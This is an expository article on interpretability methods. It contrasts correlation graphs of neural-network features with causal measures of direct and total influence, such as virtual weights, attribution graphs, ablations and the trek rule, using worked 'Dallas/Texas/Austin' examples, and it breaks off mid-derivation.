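# Correlation, partial correlation and direct influence between features in neural networks

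## How a graph is drawn from a network's activations

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and output. One of their tools that needs relatively little computation is the correlation graph. They run the network on a large body of text or images, record how strongly each part responds, and join two parts with a line when their responses rise and fall together. The idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers draw the same kind of graph from brain scans and call the links "functional connectivity". Masuda, Boyd and colleagues point out in their review *Introduction to correlation networks* that "functional" here effectively means correlational. A functional link between two brain regions does not imply an anatomical one.

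Brain researchers use correlations partly because data on the wiring are harder to get. Neural networks don't have this problem, since anyone who holds the model can look up every weight. But weights show only the capacity of one part to influence another, not whether the model uses that capacity on a given text. Methods that trace circuits in detail start from one chosen behavior, while a correlation graph covers all the parts at once, before anyone has picked a task. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) make both points about language models in *Transformer Connectomics*.

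### Layers, activations and features

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and outputs a new list. Each entry in such a list is a neuron, and its value on a particular input is its activation.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words, word fragments and special characters) and keeps one vector for each token position. Its attention layers, each made up of several "heads" that run in parallel, move information between positions. Its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers contain the neurons and process each position separately.

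The usual account of how these layers connect goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), where the running vector at each position is called the residual stream. The stream starts as the token's embedding, the vector that stands for that token. Every layer then reads the stream through a linear projection, computes something, and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. An MLP neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Two parts in different layers therefore have no dedicated connection. The earlier one adds to the stream, and the later one reads a sum that includes contributions from many other parts.

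Each node in the graph is a feature, which here means any unit inside a network that has one activation value per token (or per image, in an image network). A neuron already fits this definition. An attention head outputs a vector, so Li and colleagues use the vector's length as the head's activation.

The third common choice is a direction found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Researchers turned to these because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition: a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it cannot give each concept a neuron of its own. An SAE is a second network, trained to reproduce its input as its output through a hidden layer in which only a few entries are active at a time. Given an activation vector $h$, it computes

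$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z,$$

where $\sigma$ sets weak responses to zero. Training shrinks the gap between $h$ and $\hat h$. Each entry of $z$ is one feature's activation, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that this feature contributes to the reconstruction. The dictionaries tend to be large. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) uses published SAEs with 16,384 features per layer for Google's Gemma 2 models and 32,768 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. A close relative, the transcoder, takes the input of a sub-layer and learns to reproduce that sub-layer's output, a contrast that *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) spells out.

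Researchers now disagree about whether this second network is needed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to the output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field misread its classic evidence for superposition. A correlation graph can use either neurons or SAE features, since it requires only a column of numbers for each one.

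### One correlation, worked by hand

Suppose a feature $x$ has activations $x_1, \dots, x_L$ on $L$ tokens, with mean $\bar x$. Its variance measures how far it strays from that mean, and its covariance with a second feature $y$ measures how far the two stray together:

$$\operatorname{var}(x) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{t}(x_t-\bar x)^2, \qquad \operatorname{cov}(x,y) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{t}(x_t-\bar x)(y_t-\bar y).$$

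Covariance depends on the units. Double every activation of $y$ and the covariance doubles, although nothing about the relationship has changed. The Pearson correlation divides the units out:

$$r_{xy} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(x,y)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{var}(x)\operatorname{var}(y)}}.$$

The correlation ranges from −1 to 1. At either extreme the points $(x_t, y_t)$ lie exactly on a straight line, and at 0 there is no linear trend.

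This example uses the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" and two features, one that responds to Texas and one that pushes the model to produce the word "Austin". The values are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Token | $x$ ("Texas") | $y$ ("say Austin") | $x-\bar x$ | $y-\bar y$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| capital | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| of | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
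| Texas | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| is | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Austin | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Sum | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Both means are 1. The squared deviations add up to 14 for each feature, so each variance is 14/5 = 2.8. The covariance is 10/5 = 2, and the correlation is 2/2.8, or about 0.71. Tokens on which both features are off also count toward the correlation, contributing 4 of the 10 units in the last column.

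### From correlations to a graph

Researchers draw the graph by repeating this sum for every pair of features, over far more tokens. Li and colleagues recorded the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 tokens from the Pile, a public text collection. In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin recorded 16,384 transcoder features in each MLP layer of Gemma 3 on a million tokens of web text. With $n$ features there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, or 523,776 for the heads and about 134 million for one transcoder layer.

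In a finite sample almost none of these correlations is exactly zero, so drawing an edge for every nonzero value would connect nearly every pair of features. Researchers usually choose a cutoff $\tau$ and join two features only if $|r_{xy}| > \tau$. Some keep only positive correlations. Some use $r$ as the weight of each remaining edge, and others set every weight to 1.

Researchers then look for clusters in the graph. The simplest kind is a connected component, a set of features linked to one another by paths of edges. A popular alternative, the Louvain algorithm, merges features into groups whose internal edges carry more weight than expected by chance, given each feature's total edge weight. It doesn't need a cutoff, and Li and colleagues used all the positive correlations as weights.

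Horta, Tiddi and colleagues (2021) described an early version of the whole procedure in *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis*, calling the result a "co-activation graph". They worked on image classifiers, including a MobileNetV2 network that sorts the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. They took one activation per neuron per image, averaging across the image when a filter produced many values. They used the Spearman correlation, which applies Pearson's formula to ranks, because they did not expect linear relationships. They chose a cutoff of 0.3 by trial, aiming to keep only significant positive correlations without splitting the graph into disconnected pieces. For CIFAR-10, this left 4,012 nodes and 184,144 edges, a little over 2% of the possible pairs.

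Horta and colleagues used the graph to find classes that the network treats as similar and to identify important neurons. The graph included the output neurons, one per class, so each Louvain cluster contained some of the classes. One cluster held deer, dog and horse, another frog, bird and cat, and a third the four kinds of vehicle. To find important neurons, they ranked the nodes by PageRank, a score that is high for a node with strong edges to other high-scoring nodes, and then deleted the corresponding neurons one at a time. Accuracy fell quickly when they started from the top of the ranking, and held up much longer when they started from the bottom. A simpler score, the sum of a node's edge weights, gave no consistent result across their three datasets.

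The deletions are evidence that well-connected neurons matter to the output. They do not test any individual edge, because nobody changed one neuron and checked whether the activation of its neighbor in the graph changed. Others have since applied the method to new kinds of network. For example, *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) applies it to agents trained by trial and error.

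Horta and colleagues conceded that their choice of cutoff biases both analyses. According to Masuda and colleagues, there is still no agreed way to choose a cutoff, although the results often depend on it. For example, in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on the vector from which a driving model plans its route. They kept the 258 features that fired on between 0.5% and 50% of scenes, reduced each activation to on or off, and correlated all pairs over 106,360 scenes. At a cutoff of 0.20, 238 of the features formed a single cluster. At 0.35 there were four clusters, of 64, 36, 34 and 27 features. At 0.40 there were six, two of them with only three members. The four main clusters were still present at 0.40, though smaller, and a clustering method with no cutoff put 94.3% of the features in the same groups. The clusters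 are therefore fairly stable, but whether an individual edge appears depends a good deal on the cutoff.

The strong correlations also carry information about how well a model predicts text. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a separate graph of neurons for each stretch of text and trained a simple predictor to estimate from the graph how well the model had predicted that text. The estimates were almost as accurate when they removed up to 90% of the edges. This is a good reason to study such graphs, but a predictor can use a correlation whatever produced it.

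### Three ways for two features to correlate

Two features can correlate because one acts on the other, because a third feature carries an effect from one to the other, or because something else drives both. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced interactions between features in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and their cases include an example of each. They worked with groups of transcoder features and tested many of the links by suppressing one group's activations and observing the others.

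The first kind appears in the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". Features for the word "capital" promote "say a capital" features, which make the model name a capital city. When the researchers suppressed the "capital" features, the "say a capital" features weakened and the "Texas" features barely changed.

The same prompt also contains an effect carried through intermediate features. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which help to activate "say Austin". Suppressing "Dallas" lowered both of the others, and when the researchers swapped "Texas" for "California", the model answered "Sacramento". In a corpus with many sentences about Dallas, we would expect "Dallas" and "say Austin" to correlate, largely because of "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses "Texas", so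 the pair could correlate for both reasons.

A rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" shows how two features can share a driver. At the line break, features for the rhyming sound activate features for candidate last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" and "habit" features rise together whenever the rhyme fits both words, even if neither influences the other.

Direct interaction, indirect effects and shared upstream influence all produce the same kind of entry in the table of correlations. The entry also has no direction, since $r_{xy} = r_{yx}$. Li and colleagues list the inability to separate these three as one limitation of their graphs.

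A network's architecture can sometimes rule out direct influence between parts that correlate. Heads in one attention layer run in parallel, so none of them can act on another during a pass through the network. Li and colleagues still found correlations between such heads in Llama-3.1-8B, with an average strength of 0.36 for heads that share some of their weights and 0.18 for those that do not. Much of this must come from common input, because every head in a layer takes its input from the same residual stream. Li and colleagues regard common input as the dominant artifact in such graphs, and their primary measure already subtracts the linear effect of the stream's overall size from each head's signal. This is a simple case of partial correlation, which removes the linear effect of chosen variables before correlating what is left.

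Similarly, all 258 features in the driving model come from one vector at one moment, so an edge between two of them can't mean that one acted on the other inside the network. Two of the model's inputs, the planned route and past motion, are likely common causes of the correlations. The feature clusters recovered the planned route (straight, left or right) with 98.3% accuracy. Gagvani and colleagues also ran the model on 9,000 images, pairing each image with all six combinations of three routes and two standardized histories of past motion. Route and past motion alone accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the features.

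An edge in a correlation graph between features in different layers can have any of three explanations: the earlier feature acts on the later one directly, it acts through other features, or the two share a driver. Switching off the earlier feature should change the later one in the first two cases but not in the third. If the features that carry the indirect effect are also held fixed, only a direct effect remains.

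## What direct influence between two features means

Whether one feature directly influences another depends on which other features the researcher holds fixed. Eberhardt's *Direct Cause* starts from a definition by the philosopher James Woodward that makes this dependence explicit. Relative to a set of variables $V$, $x$ is a direct cause of $z$ if some intervention on $x$ changes $z$ while further interventions hold every other variable in $V$ at some value. Intervening on a feature in a network means overwriting its activation partway through a run and letting the later layers compute from the new value.

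Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, turns the idea into a quantity. Let $Y_{x,z}$ be the value of feature $Y$ when a researcher sets feature $X$ to $x$ and the other features in the set to $z$. The controlled direct effect of moving $X$ from $x^*$ to $x$ is

$$Y_{x,z} - Y_{x^*,z}.$$

The total effect comes from an easier experiment: change $X$ alone, let everything else respond, and record the change in $Y$.

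### Adding a feature to the set

Suppressing "Dallas" in the Dallas prompt weakens "say Austin". If the set contains only these two features, there is nothing else to hold fixed, so the influence is direct relative to that set. If "Texas" is added to the set and held fixed, the network is unchanged, but the part of the effect that ran through "Texas" disappears, and only the part that bypasses "Texas" still counts as direct.

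*Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) points out that a controlled direct effect still has a clear meaning when the set omits some mediators. It is the effect that does not pass through the variables in the set. Such omissions are normal in a language model, where an edge between two SAE features may run through dozens of attention heads and neurons that nobody included as nodes.

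A larger set of variables usually turns direct edges into mediated ones, but it can also reveal a direct edge that was undetectable before. Eberhardt constructs an example with three recorded on-off variables, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and two hidden ones, $u$ and $v$. When $y$ and $u$ are both on, switching $x$ on changes the probability of $z$ from 0.8 to 0.65 if $v$ is on, and from 0.8 to 0.9 if $v$ is off. Since $v$ is on 40% of the time, the average is $0.4 \times 0.65 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.8$, the same as with $x$ off. No experiment on the recorded variables alone can detect the direct effect. Effects cancel exactly only when the probabilities take very particular values, but they can partly cancel under much less specific conditions.

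### A linear model of direct and total effects

The arithmetic is simplest if every feature is a weighted sum of the others plus a remainder. Stack the activations of $n$ features in a vector $x$ and write

$$x = Bx + \varepsilon.$$

The entry $B_{ji}$ is the direct effect of feature $i$ on feature $j$, which is how much $x_j$ changes when $x_i$ rises by one and every other feature in the set stays fixed. The remainder $\varepsilon_j$ is the part of $x_j$ that comes from outside the set, including variation in the text. (A network normally adds no random noise as it runs.) The model assumes that the covariance matrix of the remainders, $\Omega$, is diagonal, so no two remainders are correlated.

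Solving for $x$ gives

$$x = (I-B)^{-1}\varepsilon, \qquad (I-B)^{-1} = I + B + B^2 + B^3 + \cdots$$

$B$ contains the direct effects, $B^2$ the effects that pass through one other feature, $B^3$ those that pass through two, and so on. If the features are in order of depth, no effect runs backward, and the series for $(I-B)^{-1}$ stops after at most $n$ terms. Each off-diagonal entry of $(I-B)^{-1}$ is therefore a total effect. The total effect of $i$ on $j$ is the product of the coefficients along each path from $i$ to $j$, summed over all such paths, a rule that *Graphical Criteria for Efficient Total Effect Estimation via Adjustment* (2019) traces to work from 1934. In the notation of *Distributional Equivalence and Structure Learning for Bow-free Acyclic Path Diagrams* (2015), the covariance of the activations is $(I-B)^{-1}\,\Omega\,(I-B)^{-T}$, where $-T$ means the transposed inverse.

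For an example, let feature 1 be "Dallas", feature 2 "Texas" and feature 3 "say Austin", with made-up coefficients:

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0.8 & 0 & 0\\ 0.3 & 0.5 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad (I-B)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0.8 & 1 & 0\\ 0.7 & 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrices differ below the diagonal in a single entry. "Dallas" has a direct effect of 0.3 on "say Austin" and a total effect of $0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.7$. Each number corresponds to an experiment:

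| Experiment | Change in "Texas" | Change in "say Austin" |
|---|---|---|
| Raise "Dallas" by 1, leave the rest free | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Raise "Dallas" by 1, hold "Texas" fixed | 0 | 0.3 |
| Raise "Texas" by 1, hold "Dallas" fixed | 1 | 0.5 |

To remove "Texas" from the set, we substitute its equation into the one for "say Austin", which gives $x_3 = 0.7x_1 + (0.5\varepsilon_2 + \varepsilon_3)$. The direct effect of "Dallas" on "say Austin" is now 0.7. If we remove "Dallas" instead, "Texas" still has a direct effect of 0.5, but the remainders of "Texas" and "say Austin" now both contain "Dallas", so they correlate and $\Omega$ is no longer diagonal. When we assume a diagonal $\Omega$, we therefore assume that the set contains every common cause of its members.

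A total effect can also be zero when the direct effect isn't. If the shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin" were −0.4 instead of 0.3, the two paths would cancel, and ablating "Dallas" would leave "say Austin" unchanged even though "Dallas" affects it through both paths.

As Pearl notes, the direct effect generally depends on the values at which the researcher holds the other variables, unless the system is linear. Pearl's example is a patient who takes aspirin only when receiving a certain drug, which works only in the presence of aspirin. The drug has a direct effect if aspirin is held at a normal dose, but none if it is held at zero. A natural choice is to hold each mediator at the value it had before the change, and Pearl calls the result the natural direct effect. It is hard to measure in medicine, because the same patient would have to go through the trial both with and without the drug.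 It is easy to measure in a neural network, because researchers can run a prompt once to record the activations, then run it again with one feature changed and the mediators frozen at their recorded values.

### Features in the same layer

Like the features of the driving model, two features read from the same activation vector cannot act on each other: overwriting one does not alter the vector that determines the other. In the linear model both $B_{ij}$ and $B_{ji}$ are zero. The same goes for neurons in one MLP layer. (When a model writes text, a feature can affect its neighbors on the next pass by changing the token that comes out, but within one pass it can't.)

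A same-layer edge in a correlation graph therefore needs another explanation. The two features may share inputs, or they may share a use, meaning that later layers combine them and training has shaped both to respond in the same contexts. They may also be redundant, with the dictionary containing several versions of nearly the same feature. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that involves both shared use and redundancy. On a prompt that calls for the acronym "DAG", three features of a small language model respond to the word "Digital". They respond most strongly to different letter cases and contexts, but all promote the same later features. Ameisen and colleagues merge them into one node by hand.

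In TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features, a feature can drop to zero when another feature's score overtakes it. This dependence comes from the SAE's selection rule, which is not part of the language model.

### Measuring influence when the weights are available

For features in different layers, anyone with access to the network can measure influence without using correlations. The cheapest measure needs only the weights. Suppose an earlier feature $i$ adds its activation $a_i$ times a direction $d_i$ to the residual stream, and a later feature $j$ takes the dot product of the stream with its encoder vector $e_j$. Each unit of $a_i$ then adds

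$$V_{ji} = e_j \cdot d_i$$

to the input of feature $j$, before the nonlinearity. Researchers call $V_{ji}$ a virtual weight, since the network has no such parameter and it emerges only from multiplying two others. In a stream with two dimensions, if "Texas" writes $d = (0.6, 0.8)$ and "say Austin" reads $e = (0.5, 0.25)$, the virtual weight is $0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5$. A "Texas" activation of 4 adds 2 to the input of "say Austin".

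The virtual weight covers only the path straight along the residual stream. Ameisen and colleagues distinguish this path from those on which attention heads carry the contribution to another token position, and from indirect paths through other features. Correlation graphs usually compare two features on the same token, so they can miss an effect that attention heads carry from the word "Dallas" to a position several tokens later.

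The Jacobian accounts for the computation between the two features. Let the columns of $D$ be the directions of the earlier features, the rows of $E$ be the encoder vectors of the later ones, and $J$ be the Jacobian of the computation in between. Then $W = EJD$ contains the effect of a small change in each earlier feature on the input of each later one. If the residual stream passed through unchanged, $J$ would be the identity and $W$ would contain the virtual weights. Otherwise $J$ depends on the input, so $W$ applies to only one prompt unless a researcher averages it over many.

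Whether an influence counts as direct again depends on the set of variables. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Karl Li, 2026) takes derivatives through the whole block between two SAEs, so an edge includes effects that pass through the block's neurons. Ameisen and colleagues stop the derivatives at the MLP outputs, so the same effect appears in their graphs as a path through intermediate features.

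Ameisen and colleagues represent direct influence between features in an attribution graph. They first replace the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. They then freeze two nonlinear parts at their values for the prompt: the attention patterns, which determine how much information each position takes from the others, and the factors that normalize the stream's size. This makes each feature's input a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The edge from feature $i$ to feature $j$ is the activation $a_i$ times the weight between them with those parts frozen, which equals what $i$ contributed to $j$'s input on that prompt. Extra nodes represent the parts of the activations that the transcoder fails to reproduce.

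Ameisen and colleagues calculate influence over all paths with the same series as the linear model, $A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$. Here $A$ contains the sizes of the edges, scaled so that each node's incoming edges add up to one. The resulting scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of ablating the earlier feature of each pair in the real model. That is decent agreement, though it tests total influence and not individual edges. The frozen attention patterns are a more serious limitation. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the answer "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later added attention patterns to the graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

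To check any of these measures, researchers change one feature and run the model again, holding the mediators fixed to isolate its direct effect on the other. They can set the feature to zero, replace it with its average, or add random noise. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing it with the constant that harms the model's predictions least, and activation patching uses the feature's value from a run on a different prompt. Because networks are nonlinear, these choices can give different results for the same pair of features.

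Derivatives can differ greatly from the effects of real interventions. Karl Li zeroed single features in five public pairs of TopK SAEs, each pair covering two neighboring layers of a small language model. In 74–89% of cases, this changed which features the next SAE selected, whereas a standard attribution graph keeps the original selection. On one pair, the graph's predictions had a median relative error of 0.739, where predicting no change would score 1. Reapplying the selection rule after adding the predicted changes cut the error to 0.121, so most of the error came from the SAE's cutoff and not from curvature in the model. However, the corrected predictions were worse than the original ones at forecasting the model's output on a test of subject-verb agreement.

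### Large weights between features that are never active together

Virtual weights apply to every input and take little compute to calculate, but a graph built directly from them would include many connections that do nothing useful. A dictionary contains far more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be perpendicular, and nearly every pair has a nonzero virtual weight. Many of these are interference weights, which are side effects of this crowding. Ameisen and colleagues found that two features can have a large virtual weight even if they are never active together, in which case the connection has no effect on real text.

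*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes an interference weight in a model small enough to examine exhaustively, with one layer, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a 256-dimensional stream. For the token "IN", the largest virtual weight on the direct path to the output promotes "utions" as the next token. "Utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Its measured effect on the model's output probabilities was about a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective weights from "IN". Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the model's loss by only about 0.01 nats.

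However, large weights are sometimes the important ones, so a weight's size alone is a poor guide to its importance. In the same model, a feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on tokens that begin Chinese characters, and those weights improved predictions.

Ameisen and colleagues' remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together. Their expected residual attribution (ERA) averages what the earlier feature $i$ contributes on tokens where the later feature $j$ is active, and counts other tokens as zero. The target-weighted version (TWERA) gives more weight to tokens where $j$ is strongly active:

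$$\text{ERA}_{ji} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j>0)\,a_i\big]\,V_{ji}, \qquad \text{TWERA}_{ji} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ji}.$$

The six-token example from the previous section shows how TWERA and ERA work. "Texas" had activations 0, 0, 0, 4, 2, 0 and "say Austin" had 0, 0, 0, 2, 4, 0. The average product of their activations is 16/6, and the average activation of "say Austin" is 1. With a virtual weight of 0.5, TWERA is about 1.33 and ERA is 0.5. Suppose a third feature is active only on the word "capital" and has a virtual weight of 5 to "say Austin". Both of its scores are zero because it is never active at the same time as "say Austin", even though its weight is ten times that of "Texas".

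When Ameisen and colleagues sorted the connections of a "say a game name" feature by TWERA, many more of the top entries made sense. But they found that some extremely small virtual weights scored highly because the features were so often active together. A shared driver can therefore inflate the TWERA of two features with almost no direct connection, just as it can inflate their correlation. TWERA does still require a nonzero virtual weight, which a correlation does not.

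Inhibition causes the opposite error. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features that make the model decline to answer. If the suppression works perfectly, the two kinds of feature are never active together, so both scores are zero even though the connection helps determine whether the model answers.

### Similar directions, similar activations and similar effects

Turning from weights to activations would matter less if the two always agreed. In November 2026, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, proved that they need not agree at all. They compared two features $j$ and $k$ from the same place in a network by the cosine between their decoder directions and by the similarity of their activations,

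$$\rho(j,k) = \frac{\operatorname{mean}(a_j a_k)}{\operatorname{rms}(a_j)\,\operatorname{rms}(a_k)},$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ and rms, the root mean square, is the square root of the average squared activation. This resembles a Pearson correlation but doesn't subtract the means, so for activations that are never negative it lies between 0 and 1.

Two small constructions prove that the cosine between two features' decoder directions does not determine their $\rho$. First, suppose the network represents a quantity $z$ along one direction, and the SAE assigns one feature to values of $z$ up to 2 and another to values above 2. Both features have the same decoder direction, so their cosine is 1, but they are never active together and $\rho$ is 0. Now suppose the network represents $z$ along two perpendicular directions at once, and the SAE assigns one feature to each. Their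 cosine is 0, but their activations are identical and $\rho$ is 1. In both cases the features reconstruct the activation vector exactly, so the mismatch is not a sign of a badly trained SAE.

Suvorikova and colleagues then added a causal measure: remove each feature's contribution, record how the model's output changes on every input, and compare the two patterns of change. To first order, and if the Jacobian $J$ from the features to the output is the same for all inputs, this similarity factorizes:

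$$s_{\text{causal}}(j,k) = \rho(j,k)\,\cos(Jd_j,\,Jd_k).$$

Since a cosine is at most 1 in absolute value, the causal similarity is at most $\rho$. Two features that are never active together have a linearized causal similarity of zero, whatever their directions. When $J$ varies with the input, a similar bound holds with a version of $\rho$ that weights each activation by the size of its effect on the output.

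The bound works in one direction only. Two features that are always active together can still have opposite effects on the output. Suppose $d_j$ and $d_k$ share a large component and each also have a component one tenth as large, with opposite signs. Their cosine is then 0.98. If the shared component has no effect on the later layers, only the small opposing components affect the output, and the causal similarity is $-\rho$. Causal similarity also doesn't test whether one feature acts on the other, because it only compares their effects on the output. Two features from the same activation vector can have a causal similarity of 1 with no influence between them.

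The mismatch is often small in a good SAE and severe in a bad one. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on a toy network with known features and counted a feature as found if some decoder direction matched it with a cosine of at least 0.90. In a degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features were causally inert because the matching SAE feature never fired when the true one was present, so ablating it did nothing. Only 2 of 22 were inert in a well-trained SAE, and 1 of 7 in a published SAE for GPT-2 small.

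### Why estimate influence from activations at all

Interventions measure causal effects directly, so the main reason to use correlations is that they take less computation. One pass over a corpus records every feature, and the same recordings serve for all pairs. Interventions require a new run for each feature changed. Zeroing an inactive feature does nothing, so only active ones need testing, but a transcoder like that of Ameisen and colleagues has on the order of a hundred active features per token. Testing each separately on a million tokens would take about 100 million runs and give only total effects. Interventions are more practical for a few chosen features. At the numbers of interventions that Karl Li timed, running the model again was faster than using the corrected graph.

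Virtual weights are easy to compute but much harder to evaluate. The tiny transformer of Turner and colleagues has 2.9 million parameters, which expand to about 331 million virtual weights. Measuring whether each one helps or hurts predictions would have taken too much computation even for a model this small, so they estimated the overall proportion from a sample of 7,765.

Activations also provide a summary over a whole corpus, whereas an attribution graph describes a single prompt, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Many such graphs can be combined, and ERA comes close to doing that for the residual path, but combining them first requires a suitable replacement model, which a correlation does not need.

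The most defensible use of a measure that takes little compute is probably to screen for pairs of features worth testing by intervention. Nanda recommends a gradient-based approximation to activation patching for this purpose in *Attribution Patching*, calling it a useful but flawed way to generate hypotheses for more rigorous tests. The approximation works decently for small pieces, such as the output of one attention head, but badly for the whole residual stream. A correlation graph can also screen pairs, as long as researchers don't treat a missing edge as evidence of no influence. For example, if two features are each on for 1% of tokens and one always prevents the other from firing, their on-off correlation is only about −0.01, and almost any cutoff will discard the pair.

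## Marginal correlation: what a threshold keeps and what it drops

Two features correlate to the extent that variation from the same sources reaches both. A direct influence between them can cause this, but there are usually other causes too, and their contributions can add up or cancel. Masuda and colleagues call thresholding probably the most widespread method of turning correlations into a network, and warn that it has several problems. Two of these problems remain no matter how much data a researcher collects. Features linked only indirectly can correlate more strongly than directly linked ones, and a direct influence can produce no correlation at all.

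### Covariance as a sum over routes

In the linear model $x = Bx + \varepsilon$, the activations are $x = T\varepsilon$, where $T = (I-B)^{-1}$ contains the total effects. Means don't affect covariances, so suppose that every remainder averages zero. The covariance matrix of the activations is then

$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^T] = T\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\varepsilon^T]\,T^T = (I-B)^{-1}\,\Omega\,(I-B)^{-T}.$$

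If the remainders are uncorrelated and have variances $\omega_k$, a single entry is

$$\Sigma_{ij} = \sum_k T_{ik}\,\omega_k\,T_{jk}.$$

The covariance between $i$ and $j$ is a sum with one term for each feature $k$. Each term is the product of $k$'s total effect on $i$, its total effect on $j$, and the variance that originates at $k$. A feature's total effect on itself is 1, so the term for $k = i$ covers the influence of $i$ on $j$. The terms for other features cover shared ancestors. Each total effect is a sum over directed paths, so the covariance is also a sum over pairs of directed paths that start at the same feature, one ending at $i$ and the other at $j$. Statisticians call such a pair a trek. *Half-trek criterion for generic identifiability of linear structural equation models* (2011) credits this "trek rule" to papers Wright published in 1921 and 1934.

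The Dallas model shows how the terms add up. "Dallas" has a direct effect of 0.8 on "Texas" and 0.3 on "say Austin", and "Texas" has a direct effect of 0.5 on "say Austin". If every remainder has a variance of 1, the covariance of "Texas" and "say Austin" has three parts:

| Path ending at "Texas" | Path ending at "say Austin" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| None (starts at Texas) | Texas → say Austin | 0.5 |
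| Dallas → Texas | Dallas → Texas → say Austin | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32 |
| Dallas → Texas | Dallas → say Austin | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 |
| Total | | 1.06 |

The top two rows add up to 0.82, which is the direct effect (0.5) times the full variance of "Texas" (1.64). The other 0.24 comes from "Dallas" as a common cause and would remain even if "Texas" had no effect on "say Austin". *A matrix algebra for graphical statistical models* (2024) proves that this shortcut works in any graph without cycles. The shortcut is to sum the treks whose two paths meet only at their starting point, each multiplied by the full variance of the feature where it starts.

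Dividing by the standard deviations gives correlations of 0.62 between "Dallas" and "Texas", 0.53 between "Dallas" and "say Austin", and 0.63 between "Texas" and "say Austin". The corresponding direct effects are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5. The pair with the weakest effect also has the weakest correlation, but the strongest correlation belongs to the pair with an effect of 0.5 rather than 0.8. The correlations also differ much less than the effects do.

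A common cause outside the chosen set also contributes to marginal correlation. *Algebraic Problems in Structural Equation Modeling* (Drton, 2016) gives the example of smoking in pregnancy and low birth weight, where cigarette companies could object that an unrecorded social factor causes both. The covariance of smoking and birth weight is $\lambda v + \omega$, where $\lambda$ is the direct effect of smoking, $v$ is the variance of smoking and $\omega$ is the contribution of the hidden factor. The covariance of these two variables alone can't separate $\lambda$ from $\omega$.

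### Correlation as a sum over paths of partial correlations

The trek rule requires the direct effects, which researchers usually don't know when they draw a correlation graph. Arenaza, Risau-Gusmán and Samengo (2024), in *Expansion of net correlations in terms of partial correlations*, write the marginal correlation in terms of quantities that come from the data alone. Let $p_{ij}$ be the partial correlation of features $i$ and $j$ given all the others, and let $P$ be the matrix of these values, with zeros on its diagonal. Then

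$$r_{ij} = \frac{N_{ij}}{\sqrt{N_{ii}N_{jj}}}, \qquad N = (I-P)^{-1} = I + P + P^2 + P^3 + \cdots$$

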